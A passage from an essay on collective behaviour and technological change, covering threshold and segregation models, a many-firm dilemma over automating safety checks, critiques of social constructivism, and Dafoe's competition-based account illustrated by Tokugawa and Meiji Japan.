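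In the first crowd, the person with threshold 1 decides whether 98 others riot, while the person with threshold 99 decides only for himself. Both could have chosen differently, and neither knows which position he is in. Engels's picture fails here because one person's contribution may range from almost none of the outcome to almost all of it, depending on who else is there.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned whether one person would have so much influence in practice. Granovetter's rioters wait for ever at one short of their threshold and then join with certainty. Macy and Evtushenko made the decision a matter of probability and let people drop out again:

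p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here *p* is the chance that a person takes part, *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already taking part, and *m* sets how sharply people respond. The paper mostly uses *m* = 0.2, at which people depart from Granovetter's rule about 3 per cent of the time on average. In the square with one broken window, each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 45 per cent chance of joining the riot in the next round, so the riot can spread despite the gap in thresholds.

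They then simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with thresholds averaging 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Under his fixed rule, about a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the small amount of randomness, every crowd was rioting within about 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 took about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained hard to predict. Predictability also improved much less when thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 99. Still, the simulations suggest that the outcome in a large crowd depends less on who happens to be missing and more on how keen people are in general, so each person has less influence but the outcome follows the group's wishes more closely.

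Evidence from real groups is harder to find. Granovetter reported a test by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse otherwise. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions.

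Someone can also have a low threshold for joining in without wanting the result. Granovetter illustrated this with interviews that the sociologist David Matza had conducted with delinquent boys. Most of them did not particularly want to steal cars, but none could say so without losing status, so each had a low threshold.

### Sorting

Giddens's example of coins on a chessboard, which he used to illustrate a pattern nobody intended, comes from Schelling's work on segregation. Schelling began with a simpler version, a row of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order. Each symbol represents a person whose neighbourhood is the four nearest people on either side. People are content if at least half of those eight neighbours are of their own kind. Those who are discontented take turns, from left to right, moving to the nearest place where they would be content, without trying to predict what the others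 will do.

At the start, 26 of the 70 members of the row were discontented. After two rounds of moves, all were content, and the row had turned into six solid blocks of about a dozen each. On average, 81.5 per cent of a member's neighbours were of its own kind, though no member needed more than 50 per cent to be content. Thirty of the 70 had no neighbour of the other kind.

The two-dimensional version gave similar results. Schelling scattered 138 stars and zeros over a board of 208 squares, leaving the rest empty so that members of either group could move. A member's neighbourhood was the eight squares around it, and at least half of its neighbours again had to be like itself. Before anyone moved, an average of about half of each member's neighbours were like itself. Afterwards, the average share was about five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars.

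The separation grows because every move changes the neighbourhood for others. When a star leaves a mixed area, the stars who stay have one fewer star near them, and some may now want to leave too. The area it moves to becomes slightly better for stars and slightly worse for zeros.

The separation in Schelling's main example was avoidable. He shows that two groups can share a neighbourhood only if the minimum shares they demand add up to no more than 1. If one group insists on three-quarters and the other on a third, the total is 13/12, and no pattern of moves can bring them together. In his main example each group demands half, so the total is exactly 1 and mixing is possible. A row that alternated stars and zeros would have satisfied everyone, but the members never found this arrangement because each looked only for the nearest acceptable spot.

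A segregated pattern is harder to undo than to avoid. If people will accept being in a minority but not a tiny one, a group could make the other group's area mixed by moving there together. But nobody wants to move first. Schelling concluded that people acting individually can often change only their own position within the overall result.

He also found a case in which restricting movement helped. When the minority was small, he limited how far its members could move and let them accept three like neighbours out of eight if they could find nothing better within reach. They formed more clusters, which then grew, and everyone ended up with the half share of like neighbours they had originally wanted. They also travelled less far than when they could move freely.

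No single move changes the degree of segregation much. Schelling found that the order of moves affected which areas of the board filled with stars, but had little effect on how segregated the board looked overall. The degree of segregation depends far more on the rule everyone follows and on whether the random starting pattern has enough small clusters for people to join.

The model deliberately leaves out organized discrimination and the economic sorting that separates rich from poor. Schelling accepted that his subject might be less important than either. A notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in the United States. That is a fair warning about history, since the model shows that mild preferences could be enough to separate people, not that they did. Because mild preferences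 could be enough, nobody can infer from a segregated map that the residents are hostile to one another. Schelling also thought that a pattern started by economic differences might outlast them, because by then people would have become conscious of colour in choosing where to live.

### Ten firms and a safety check

Everyone in Schelling's row ended up content, at least by the standard he gave them, but a many-person dilemma leaves everyone worse off, even if they all understand exactly what is happening.

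Suppose that ten firms in the same trade inspect their equipment by hand. Automating the inspection saves a firm 3, say in millions of pounds a year. But the automated check misses some faults, and an accident at any firm raises insurance premiums for all of them. Each firm that automates therefore costs every firm 0.5, itself included. If *k* firms automate, with *b* = 3 for the saving and *c* = 0.5 for the cost, the payoffs are

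firm that automates: b − ck

firm that does not: −ck

If *j* of the other nine firms automate, a firm gets b − c(j + 1) by automating and −cj by keeping the manual check. Automating therefore leaves it b − c = 2.5 better off, however many of the others automate.

The other nine can do the same calculation. If all ten automate, each gets 3 − 5 = −2, whereas each would get 0 if none did.

| Firms that automate | Each one that automates gets | Each one that does not gets |
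|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −2 | – |

The trap exists whenever a firm's saving is larger than the harm it does to itself but smaller than the total harm it does to all ten firms. Here the saving is 3, the harm to itself is 0.5, and the total harm is 5. None of Merton's five sources applies, since nobody is ignorant or mistaken and each firm has considered all the consequences for itself.

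Suppose one firm refuses to automate while the other nine go ahead. It gets −4.5 instead of −2, and each of the others gets −1.5 instead of −2. The refusal does some good overall, because the nine gain 4.5 between them while the firm loses 2.5. But the firm bears the whole loss, and nine of the ten manual checks are still gone. Each manager can act otherwise, as Giddens would insist, but none can get back to 0 by acting alone.

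A binding rule that stops all ten firms from automating gives each one 0, which is 2 more than it gets when all of them automate. A fine above 2.5 would make the manual check the better choice for each manager, even if managers became no more public-spirited. A promise alone would be weaker, because if nine firms kept it, the tenth could break it and get 2.5 instead of 0.

The agreement does not need to include every firm. If seven firms keep the manual check and three automate, the seven each get −1.5, which is better than −2. If only six keep the check, they each get exactly −2 and gain nothing from the agreement. With seven in the agreement, the three firms outside it do best, getting 1.5 each, so each of the seven would rather be outside it too.

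According to a 1969 magazine report quoted in Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, ice hockey players went without helmets because of vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. Helmets would spread, according to the report, only through fear of injury or a rule making them compulsory. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times reports that players who go without helmets when they have the choice almost always favour such a rule in secret ballots. These preferences are consistent because a player who wears a helmet alone may be at a disadvantage that disappears when everyone has to wear one.

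Granovetter objected that such models usually assume that everyone is alike and decides at the same time. The ten-firm result holds without either assumption. If the savings differ, every firm that saves more than 0.5 still gains by automating. If the firms decide one after another, each still gains 2.5 by automating.

The result is more sensitive to the assumption that the firms choose only once. Suppose they choose every year, and all keep the manual check until one firm automates, after which they all automate permanently. The first firm to automate gains 2.5 in the first year and then loses 2 in every later year, so it is worse off overall by the third year. Firms that care enough about the future could therefore keep the manual check without a regulator, provided they can see what the others are doing and believe the others will retaliate.

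The payoffs also cover only the firms. The same arithmetic could describe ten firms in a price cartel, where each gains by undercutting the rest but all ten lose profit if everyone does it. Those firms would also welcome a binding rule against undercutting, and their customers would be right to oppose it. With the safety check, workers and people living near the plants would probably support the rule, as the firms do.

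## Whether studies of design refute claims about large-scale patterns

Suppose a sociologist spends a year at one of the ten firms deciding whether to automate their safety checks. She learns that the safety manager wanted a slower and more thorough program, that the insurers sent nobody to the meetings, and that the engineers rejected one product partly because they disliked its screen. She correctly concludes that people shaped the automated check and that it could have taken another form. But she could not learn, even from a perfect record of those meetings, whether the other nine firms were automating too, or how much all ten would pay in higher premiums if they did.

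Much of the evidence for social constructivism comes from studies like hers, which look closely at one design. That evidence counts against claims about technology as a whole only if a researcher looking so closely at one design could have noticed if those claims were true.

### Close and distant views

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa surveyed ten years of writing on technology by historians, philosophers and sociologists, and found no agreement about determinism. Philosophers were its most enthusiastic advocates. Among historians, the extremes were business historians who thought technology had determined the structure of the modern firm and labour historians who described workers limiting the effects of their managers' new machines or rejecting them. Historians of cities, physical science and technology were in between.

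Misa's main argument, however, concerned the scale of analysis, meaning the span of time, space and organization that a study covers. Only writers who took a macro perspective, looking at whole economies or long periods, gave machines a causal role in history. Misa thought that writers who took a micro perspective, looking at a workshop or a single invention, could not have done so.

Constructivists can treat this as a point in their favour. A historian who studies a factory town closely finds owners, mechanics, magistrates and strikers, all with their own reasons, and the steam engine that seemed from a distance to have made the town no longer looks like a cause. But if close study can never reveal the machine as a cause, then failing to find it that way is no evidence that it had no effect. A researcher who interviewed all 70 members of Schelling's row after they had finished moving would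 find nobody who had wanted segregation, even though their moves had produced six solid blocks.

Studying history from a distance also distorts it. A historian who compares the factories of 1800 with those of 1900 sees few of the designs that failed or the strikes that delayed a machine, so change looks smoother than it was. Misa's survey also leaves open whether large-scale work turns people into determinists or whether determinists prefer large-scale work.

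Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, found much the same split between two academic fields. Theorists of modernity such as Weber and Giddens work on the large scale and often treat technology as a black box. Sociologists of technology do examine it, but mostly on small and middle scales, and Brey complains that they treat society as a black box instead. He thinks the theorists share the blame, because many of their claims are speculative and untested.

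Human agency is harder to put first on a large scale, partly because adopting a technology has lasting effects on how people organize themselves. *Machinations on Politics and Technology* points out that people adopt technologies, but that adoption then requires matching forms of organization. For example, when a firm chooses to buy an assembly line, its workers must then arrive at the same time.

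Misa later proposed that researchers study technology on several scales in the same study. They would state whether they were using the micro, meso (middle) or macro scale, and work out how to move between them. Otherwise, he feared, their framing of the question would determine what they found. A study of the ten firms along these lines would cover the engineers' meetings, then the insurance market that makes each firm pay for the others' accidents, and then the spread of automated inspection through the economy. The proposal is sensible, though it offers more guidance on what to connect than on what to do when the results conflict.

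### Infrastructure

The effect of scale is easiest to see in roads, power grids and telephone networks. Edwards (2003), in *Infrastructure and Modernity*, considered such systems on scales of force, time and social organization. On the scale of force, for example, people in a town with storm drains can ignore rain until a flood exceeds what the engineers allowed for. On the scale of time, a telephone network seems fixed to someone making a call, but a historian studying a century of its development sees repeated change. On the scale of social organization, a standards committee chooses between socket designs, while a household uses the socket already in the wall. Edwards argued that infrastructure and modern societies shape each other, and that the scale of a study affects which direction of influence a researcher sees.

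*The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016) reports that he also criticized students of technology for preferring new and rapidly changing high technology to the mature systems everyone relies on. This preference matters for the argument about control, because people usually have the most choice while a technology is new. Bicycle makers in the 1880s could still try both large and small wheels. Someone designing a new kettle for Britain can choose its shape, colour and material, but has to make it work at about 230 volts.

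A design that could have turned out differently can still be almost impossible for anyone to change later. Mains voltage did not have to be 230 volts, and American kettles run at about 120. A constructivist could explain how each country arrived at its figure, but that history would not help a kettle designer, because changing the voltage now would mean replacing or adapting equipment in every home.

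Routine helps hold such systems in place. In *Infrastructuration*, Edwards (2019) argues that every infrastructure requires its users to learn certain habits, which become part of the infrastructure once people perform them without thinking. He believes that these habits create their own path dependence, meaning that earlier choices narrow later ones. But this doesn't make the path inevitable. A 2007 workshop report by Edwards, Jackson and colleagues, quoted in *Scaffolding, Hard and Soft*, lists serendipity and tinkering alongside path dependence among the factors that shape how infrastructure grows.

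People sometimes change even a deeply settled system. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967. But the change took several years of preparation and a government with authority over every road in the country, and no group of motorists could safely have started it on their own.

Constructivists can study infrastructure too, as Edwards does. In *On making infrastructure visible*, Pinch draws on his own experience of local politics to study disputes over traffic-calming, invisible dog fences and eruvs, which are boundaries within which observant Jews may carry things on the Sabbath. His cases show that ordinary people can contest mundane infrastructure, and that they care what it means as well as what it does. But somebody objected in each of these cases, so they provide little evidence about the much larger amount of infrastructure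 that nobody thinks to dispute.

### Winner's objections and the replies

Winner, who wrote *Autonomous Technology*, attacked constructivism in a conference address published as *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993). He praised the constructivists for their careful empirical work and for questioning the line between the technical and the social, but he found the black box they had opened "remarkably hollow". He complained that they explained how a technology arose but not what it did to people afterwards. Because their method began with "relevant" social groups, he argued, it could overlook people whom a technology affected but who had no say in it. He also thought that by concentrating on these groups' immediate interests and problems, constructivists missed deeper economic and cultural structures that might have shaped the choices of all the groups.

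He added a moral complaint, that by declining to judge between interests the constructivists had in effect accepted the status quo.

The sociologist Mark Elam replied in *Anti anticonstructivism or laying the fears of a Langdon Winner to rest* (1994). The title recalls the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's lecture "Anti Anti-Relativism", which argued, without defending relativism itself, that the fear of it was largely unfounded. According to a library abstract, Elam held that anticonstructivism is more destructive than constructivism. If that summary is fair, Elam was answering the moral complaint, which leaves open whether constructivist studies can detect large-scale patterns.

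Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, answered Winner at greater length. He argued that constructivist relativism is only a rule of method for explaining success and failure, and does not commit anyone to thinking all technologies equally good. He also denied that constructivists dismiss technology's effects, since they want to study those effects together with society's influence on design. He admitted that groups differ in power and that most designs are not settled by democratic agreement. In his view, weaker groups usually know their own interests quite well, and need practical tools and resources more than a philosopher's moral advice.

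Aibar drew a hopeful conclusion from the case studies. If some groups without technical training have shaped technologies, nothing in principle prevents others from doing so. He added that people can reopen a settled design at any stage if they do enough work. Both claims are plausible, but most of Winner's worry was about whether people can do this in practice and how much work it takes.

Aibar also wrote that no single key actor has priority in the making of a technology, meaning that nobody is in a privileged position to judge it objectively. This fits Heisenberg's account of the worldwide spread of technology, which did not blame any person or group.

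Winner accepted that designs could have been different. Aibar quotes him as saying that the one helpful insight in these studies was that choices are available and outside forces do not foreordain the course of technology. He and the constructivists agreed about individual designs, so more case studies of the same kind could not have settled their disagreement.

### Technological frames and rules of access

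Wiebe Bijker had meanwhile added the concept of a technological frame to the method, which partly meets the complaint about deeper structures. A frame is the set of goals, key problems, theories, rules of thumb, testing procedures and model examples that members of a group share when they deal with a technology. It makes some options obvious and keeps others from coming up. Car designers who test every prototype for speed and comfort will spend little time on how to reduce the number of journeys. Aibar argues that frames therefore reveal the decisions that never reach the agenda, which Winner had accused constructivists of ignoring.

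In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman (2002) argue that frames are a good start but do not go far enough. They object that Bijker locates a frame between the members of a group, although much of what it contains comes from older values and institutions that the members did not create. They also object to his method of finding groups, "rolling a snowball", which means interviewing a few participants, asking them who else matters, and continuing until no new names appear. Participants may not think to mention a group that never took part.

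They also argue that Bijker reports which group won without explaining why. They attribute the outcome to structure, which they define much as Giddens did, though he would have been less comfortable with their premise that people face structures as something external.

Klein and Kleinman propose, among other things, starting with the design forum, the setting in which people decide on a design. The researcher asks what rules governed access to it and who had the power to exclude others. Klein and Kleinman apply this to Bijker's own history of fluorescent lighting. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies chose a high-intensity lamp, which would keep customers buying both bulbs and power, over a high-efficiency lamp that would have let them buy less electricity. Bijker mentions in passing that nobody informed the public. Klein and Kleinman think the closed forum may explain the choice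 of lamp better than any shared frame does. A few large firms could organize more easily than millions of customers who each had little at stake.

The two industries were not equals either. The manufacturers gave in to the electricity companies' demands because they knew they could not promote any kind of lighting without the companies' help. In constructivist terms this was closure, since the argument stopped, but it stopped because one side depended on the other.

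The proposal also changes the interpretation of a much larger episode, the failure of the rural American movement against the motor car. Pinch and Ronald Kline had suggested that rural people dropped their opposition once cars could handle country roads and the advantages became clear. Klein and Kleinman reply that some people surely kept objecting, and that a historian should ask why they were ineffective. To answer that, the historian would have to compare the movement's money and organization with the car industry's, and look at advertising and falling prices.

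Rules of access do not predict outcomes by themselves. Klein and Kleinman cite Gordon Adams, who argues that a small circle makes most American defence procurement decisions and shuts others out, so that weapons serve the interests of the few. They also cite Thomas McNaugher, who argues that so many groups can influence American weapons projects that managers keep adding features and the design never settles. Both may be right about different projects or stages, but the rules are only the start of an explanation. Klein and Kleinman say their main interest is conceptual, and their evidence is other people's case studies, which they reinterpret.

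Their method largely answers Winner's complaint about excluded groups and partly answers the one about structures. But its subject is still the form a technology takes. A country's electricity use for lighting also depends on how many lamps people buy and how long they leave them on, which nobody in the lamp makers' forum decided.

### The complaint about hindsight

Winner criticized constructivism again in 2001, in an essay called "Where Technological Determinism Went". He observed that almost everyone outside the universities still believed that people must scramble to keep up with technical developments whose course was not open to deliberation. To him, constructivists seemed not to notice how far their theories had moved from this belief. He granted that their concepts were useful for reconstructing past choices and imagining how things might have gone, but found them "distinctly impotent"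 for questions that people face now.

The historian G. Pascal Zachary revived the complaint in May 2026 in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, where he quotes both passages and says that nothing fundamental has changed. His main example is an October 2025 video lecture in which the American senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Zachary thinks that Sanders, like nearly every prominent American who discusses AI, treats it as a force that acts on society from outside, a view that scholars of technology have spent decades rejecting. He wants these scholars to go back to Winner and, as a thought experiment, take determinist analysis seriously, because the constraints that technical systems impose may deserve more attention than they get.

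Sanders is an awkward example of determinism, however. Zachary reports that he also says the harm is not inevitable, and that he proposes a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. Someone who believed that technology determines its own social effects would have no reason to propose either. His position is closer to the view that nobody currently controls the process but a legislature could change where it leads.

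Zachary's other main example rather helps the constructivists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb might soon be possible and hinted at German interest in uranium. The American bomb project grew out of that warning, although Zachary writes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort of its own. People who think a technology is coming regardless of what they do may hurry to build it first. Their belief is then a social cause of the technology, which constructivists are well equipped to study.

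"Impotent" is also too strong. A regulator could ask Klein and Kleinman's questions about an AI system while its makers were still designing it, and find out who was missing from the meetings. Aibar mentions constructive technology assessment, a practice based partly on constructivist findings that tries to influence a technology during its development instead of measuring the damage later. But Winner was right that interpretative flexibility gives a legislator little guidance. She can learn from it that a technology could turn out differently, but she still has to find out whose actions would change it.

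### One design and a thousand

Case studies have refuted some general claims. *Critical Constructivism*, an exposition of Andrew Feenberg's approach, says that scholars can no longer assume technology follows a unique track and deduce its social consequences from that. The bicycle and the fluorescent lamp are good evidence for this, because each had workable rivals that would have benefited different groups. They also count against Ellul's claim that technique develops only by its own laws, since a single exception refutes a law meant to govern every case. A follower of Ellul might reply, however, that the high-intensity lamp was a very efficient way to sell electricity.

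A claim about the total is different, and a simple model can show why. Suppose manufacturers bring out 1,000 household gadgets, one after another, each powered either by electricity or by hand. In one country, every design team debates the choice for itself, and each gadget has an even chance of being electric. A second country starts with one existing gadget of each kind, and each team picks an earlier gadget at random and copies its power source. Before the process starts, any given gadget in the second country also has an even chance of being electric.

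In the first country the average number of electric gadgets is 500, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 15.8

so the total will fall between 469 and 531 about 95 per cent of the time. In the second country every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and it will fall in that range only about 6 per cent of the time. A historian who studied one gadget in either country might find the same thing, a team that could have decided otherwise, but would learn very little about the total.

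Now suppose that the teams in the first country lean towards electricity, so that each gadget has a 90 per cent chance of being electric. The number of electric gadgets will nearly always fall between 870 and 930. About 100 gadgets will still be hand-powered, and each of them is proof that electricity was not inevitable. Determinists would therefore be wrong to say that any particular gadget had to be electric, even though they would be nearly right about the country's total.

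In the second country, early teams have far more influence than late ones. If the first of the 1,000 gadgets is electric, the expected electric share of the rest rises from a half to two-thirds, while the last team affects only its own product. But as in Granovetter's crowd, the first team may not know how much depends on it, and so can hardly use that influence to steer the total.

So each design can be contingent whether or not the total is predictable. *Explaining large historical change* (2020) argues similarly that historical outcomes can be highly contingent even though real causal mechanisms operate in the society that produces them. To find out which kind of total a society faces, researchers would need to compare many designs, in several countries if possible, and check whether they tend in the same direction and whether the teams are copying one another. Combining the constructivists'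 existing case studies would not be enough, because researchers tend to choose technologies that people argued about.

Macro-historians who report a general trend also have to explain why real designers would lean the same way when each could have done something else, whereas the teams' lean towards electricity is an assumption of the model. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has looked for the explanation in competition, which can favour some freely chosen designs over others.

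## How competition can select outcomes that nobody intends

Suppose again that 1,000 teams each design a household gadget, and each is as likely to choose hand power as electricity. About 500 of the gadgets will be electric. If nine in ten of the electric gadgets sell well enough to stay on the market, but only one in ten of the hand-powered ones do, shops will end up with about 450 electric gadgets and 50 hand-powered ones. About 90 per cent of the surviving gadgets will be electric even though the teams did not favour electricity. A strong preference for electricity among the teams could have produced the same result.

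Biologists call this kind of process selection. Here, customers select through their individual purchases, and none of them is trying to decide what share of the country's gadgets should be electric. In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) argued that rivalry between firms and between states has shaped whole societies in a similar way.

### A critic's term

Dafoe first looked at how scholars use the phrase "technological determinism". He reviewed the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for it in each of three leading journals, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*. From these 60 references, he concluded that scholars mostly use the phrase to dismiss other people's claims. When hardly anyone defends a view under its usual name, critics can easily pick the crudest version to refute, though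 this doesn't show that the critics were wrong.

He had met this attitude as a student. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled starting a doctorate at Cornell hoping to explain long-run patterns in history. People in the department told him that this was technological determinism, a straw man position that no serious scholar held.

Dafoe separates several claims that people group together as technological determinism. One is that builders can use technology to pursue political aims, as when the straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Another is that large systems gain momentum because people have invested money and skill in them. A third, Winner's picture of a society adrift on a sea of unintended consequences, doesn't imply any particular direction.

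Dafoe thought that many societies had often moved in the same direction, and none of these claims explains why. Over the centuries, people have learned to travel faster, build higher and use more energy. He also pointed to West Germany and Japan, which were devastated in the Second World War but whose economies returned to roughly their pre-war paths within a decade or so.

He argues that free choice on a small scale can coexist with regular patterns on a large scale. In the interview he gave the hypothetical example of scientists studying the sea. One group studies how wind makes ripples, and another studies the waves from thrown rocks. Someone else, who has travelled the world, has noticed that the water rises and falls with the position of the Moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss this "Moon determinist" merely because nobody could yet say how the Moon moves water, but they would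 be right to ask for an explanation. Dafoe thinks that historians who report large-scale trends owe a similar explanation, and he offers competition as the answer.

### Military-economic adaptationism

The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". His theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, holds that this competition limits the development of sociotechnical systems (machines and the skills and organization that go with them) to a narrow range of paths.

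The argument depends on three conditions. First, groups must have different practices and be able to pass them on or copy those of other groups. Second, some of these practices must make a group richer or stronger in war. Third, competition must be intense enough that groups without the useful practices either adopt them or lose land, people or money to groups that have them.

When all three hold, a trend can appear without anyone aiming at it. The first ruler to equip an army with muskets has an advantage until the neighbours have muskets too. After that, they all pay for muskets and none is safer than before, but a ruler who went back to bows would be in danger. The process then repeats with the next improvement. Inventors may try all kinds of things, but the changes that last are mostly those that add to wealth or military strength.

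A practice can last without being good for the people who live with it. Dafoe mentions farming, which seems to have left the typical person in worse health for thousands of years. Farmers can feed more people from an acre than foragers can, so farming groups could outnumber and displace their neighbours even if each farmer ate worse.

If the theory is right, people have the most freedom over things that make little difference to wealth or war. A government can put whatever it likes on its coins, but it can't go without steel for long if its neighbours have it. Societies that are hard to reach can hold on longer than exposed ones to ways of life that make them poorer or weaker in war. Reformers should expect the whole system to counteract some of their efforts, and Dafoe advises them to look for places where their efforts will have a lasting effect.

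One of his examples comes from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long generated electricity in small local systems, which suited its tradition of local government. These systems were expensive, and war made the expense hard to bear, so Parliament created a national grid. (In the interview Dafoe dates this to the Second World War, but the pressure came from the First, and the grid was running before the Second began.) British politicians did prefer local control, but they gave it up when it cost too much.

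Dafoe treats this theory as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which does not specify what does the selecting. Pinch and Bijker also described alternating variation and selection, but in their history cyclists, engineers and the public did the selecting by their own standards. Dafoe can accept that account for the bicycle. He imagines layers of selection, with individual psychology and culture at the bottom, economic and military competition above them, and the natural environment at the top, since a society that defeats all its neighbours may still exhaust its soil. Someone who invents a new kind of art can make the first piece to please herself, but to get it into every town, she needs money and has to avoid offending anyone powerful enough to stop her.

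### Adopting the goals that competition rewards

Selection by replacement alone is slow. Suppose that 1 per cent of societies have adopted a new way of life, and that in each decade their numbers grow by a fraction *s* relative to the rest. The odds, meaning the number that have the new way divided by the number that don't, then follow

odds after *n* decades = starting odds × (1 + *s*)ⁿ

With an advantage of 10 per cent a decade, the new way takes about 960 years to go from 1 per cent of societies to 99 per cent. Railways and steam engines spread over much of the world in a fraction of that time, so most societies must have copied them before they could be replaced by societies that already had them.

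Dafoe explains much of this copying by vicarious selection, in which people test their choices against imagined competition before real competition can harm them. Aircraft designers, for example, test model wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones before a pilot's life depends on them. Similarly, a manager cuts costs before the firm goes bankrupt, and a government reforms its army before anyone invades.

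After a generation or two, people may hold these goals for their own sake. A minister who builds railways may sincerely admire them because he learned at school that great nations are industrial. If his diary is enthusiastic about railways and never mentions an enemy, a historian might conclude that culture explains why he built them. Dafoe would say that culture is part of the explanation, but that competition is one reason schools taught him to admire industry. Wars are common over centuries but rare in any given week, so someone who studies events closely will usually see people pursuing these goals rather than responding to the threat of war.

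This makes the theory apply to far more cases, but also makes it harder to test. Dafoe concedes in the interview that one could equally attribute the behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness, and calls this a methodological challenge. To address it, he looked for a society that had gone against what competition rewards and later openly felt competitive pressure.

### Guns in Japan

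He chose the case of Japan under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868. The popular account comes from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. In this account, the Japanese had excellent firearms by the late sixteenth century but went back to the sword after 1637 for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Dafoe tells much the same story in the interview. He says the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology.

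Historians of Japan reject most of this. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings for English readers. Peasants in the main parts of one domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The 955 households of a mountain district had 436 guns for hunting in 1745 and 586 by 1836. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200.

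The Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered the "sword hunt" of 1588 mainly to stop peasants wearing swords, so that anyone could tell a warrior from a farmer. It was not a general disarmament. The first article of the order told peasants to give up every kind of weapon, including guns, but the second mentioned only swords. Villagers went on using guns against boar and deer, and in time came to control the guns carefully. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because it judged him selfish.

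The popular account is partly true. From 1607 the shogunate restricted authorized gunmaking to one town and required the gunsmiths there to get permission for their orders. It later paid them stipends even when they had no orders. The Japanese kept their guns but did little to improve them. Flintlocks reached Japan in 1643, but most Japanese guns remained matchlocks, which use a smouldering cord to ignite the powder.

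This correction is compatible with the theory, which predicts that weapons will improve slowly where nobody has to fight. But it makes Japan a less striking example of a people choosing against their own military interest, because a shogun who had just defeated his rivals had a strong military reason to keep them short of new guns.

Japan's earlier history may be better evidence. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, treats sixteenth-century Europe and Japan as a virtual experiment, because gunpowder weapons reached both and their armies changed in similar ways. He asks whether the guns caused the changes, but what happened next is more relevant to Dafoe's argument. While rival Japanese lords were at war, they adopted guns so quickly that within fifty years about three in ten soldiers in Japan's invasion of Korea carried firearms. European states kept fighting one another after the 1630s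 and kept improving their weapons, whereas the Japanese lords stopped fighting and their weapons improved more slowly. Weapons changed faster when competition was more intense, but the shogunate's restrictions began at about the same time as the peace, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Perry's ships and the Meiji reforms

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Two of the ships were steamers, which could move against the wind. According to Dafoe, when the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned, Perry said that he would bring more. He did, and in 1854 the shogunate signed a treaty.

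Many samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, wanted to drive the foreigners out. The Chōshū domain fired on foreign ships in 1863, and the next year a foreign fleet destroyed its guns. A British squadron bombarded the capital of the Satsuma domain in 1863. Both domains then bought modern Western weapons, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate in the emperor's name. The new Meiji government sent officials abroad to study Western industry and law, abolished the domains in 1871, and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it ended samurai stipends and banned samurai from wearing swords in public.

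Samurai led the campaign to save Japan from foreigners, and within ten years the government they created had abolished their class, which few of them had wanted. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, an army of conscripts defeated them.

The Japanese reformers' slogan, "rich country, strong army", fairly summarises what military-economic competition rewards. To a schoolchild in 1900, this may have seemed a natural goal for a nation. But in 1868 everyone could see the threat behind it, which is why Dafoe finds the case so clear. In most countries people had adopted such goals long before, and they often copied powerful neighbours out of admiration.

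Japan could also have lost its independence. Lorge (2012), in *Japan and the wars of unification*, contrasts Japan with the many societies that Western colonialism disrupted. The theory predicts that a weaker society will adapt or lose ground, but it doesn't predict which, and that question mattered most to the Japanese.

The timing depended a good deal on geography and on other countries. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that the sea gave Japan a freedom it would not have had on the steppes of Asia. Much of the gap in weapons was also recent. *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024) describes the 1840s to the 1860s as one of the largest revolutions in military technology. A commodore arriving in 1800 would have come under sail, with smooth-bore muskets that were better than matchlocks, but not dramatically better.

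### How strong the competition must be

Competition has to be stronger than whatever pulls people the other way. Suppose that societies with some harsh but profitable practice grow by a fraction *s* relative to the others in each decade, and that a fraction *m* of them then give it up because they dislike it. The share of societies with the practice settles at

share = [(1 + *s*)(1 − *m*) − 1] / *s*

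or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. With an advantage of 10 per cent and 5 per cent giving up each decade, 45 per cent of societies keep the practice. If more than about 9 per cent give up each decade, it dies out. With an advantage of 50 per cent and 5 per cent giving up, 85 per cent keep it. So moderate competition may leave room for several ways of life indefinitely, and a trend that looks inevitable needs either a large advantage or very few people willing to refuse it.

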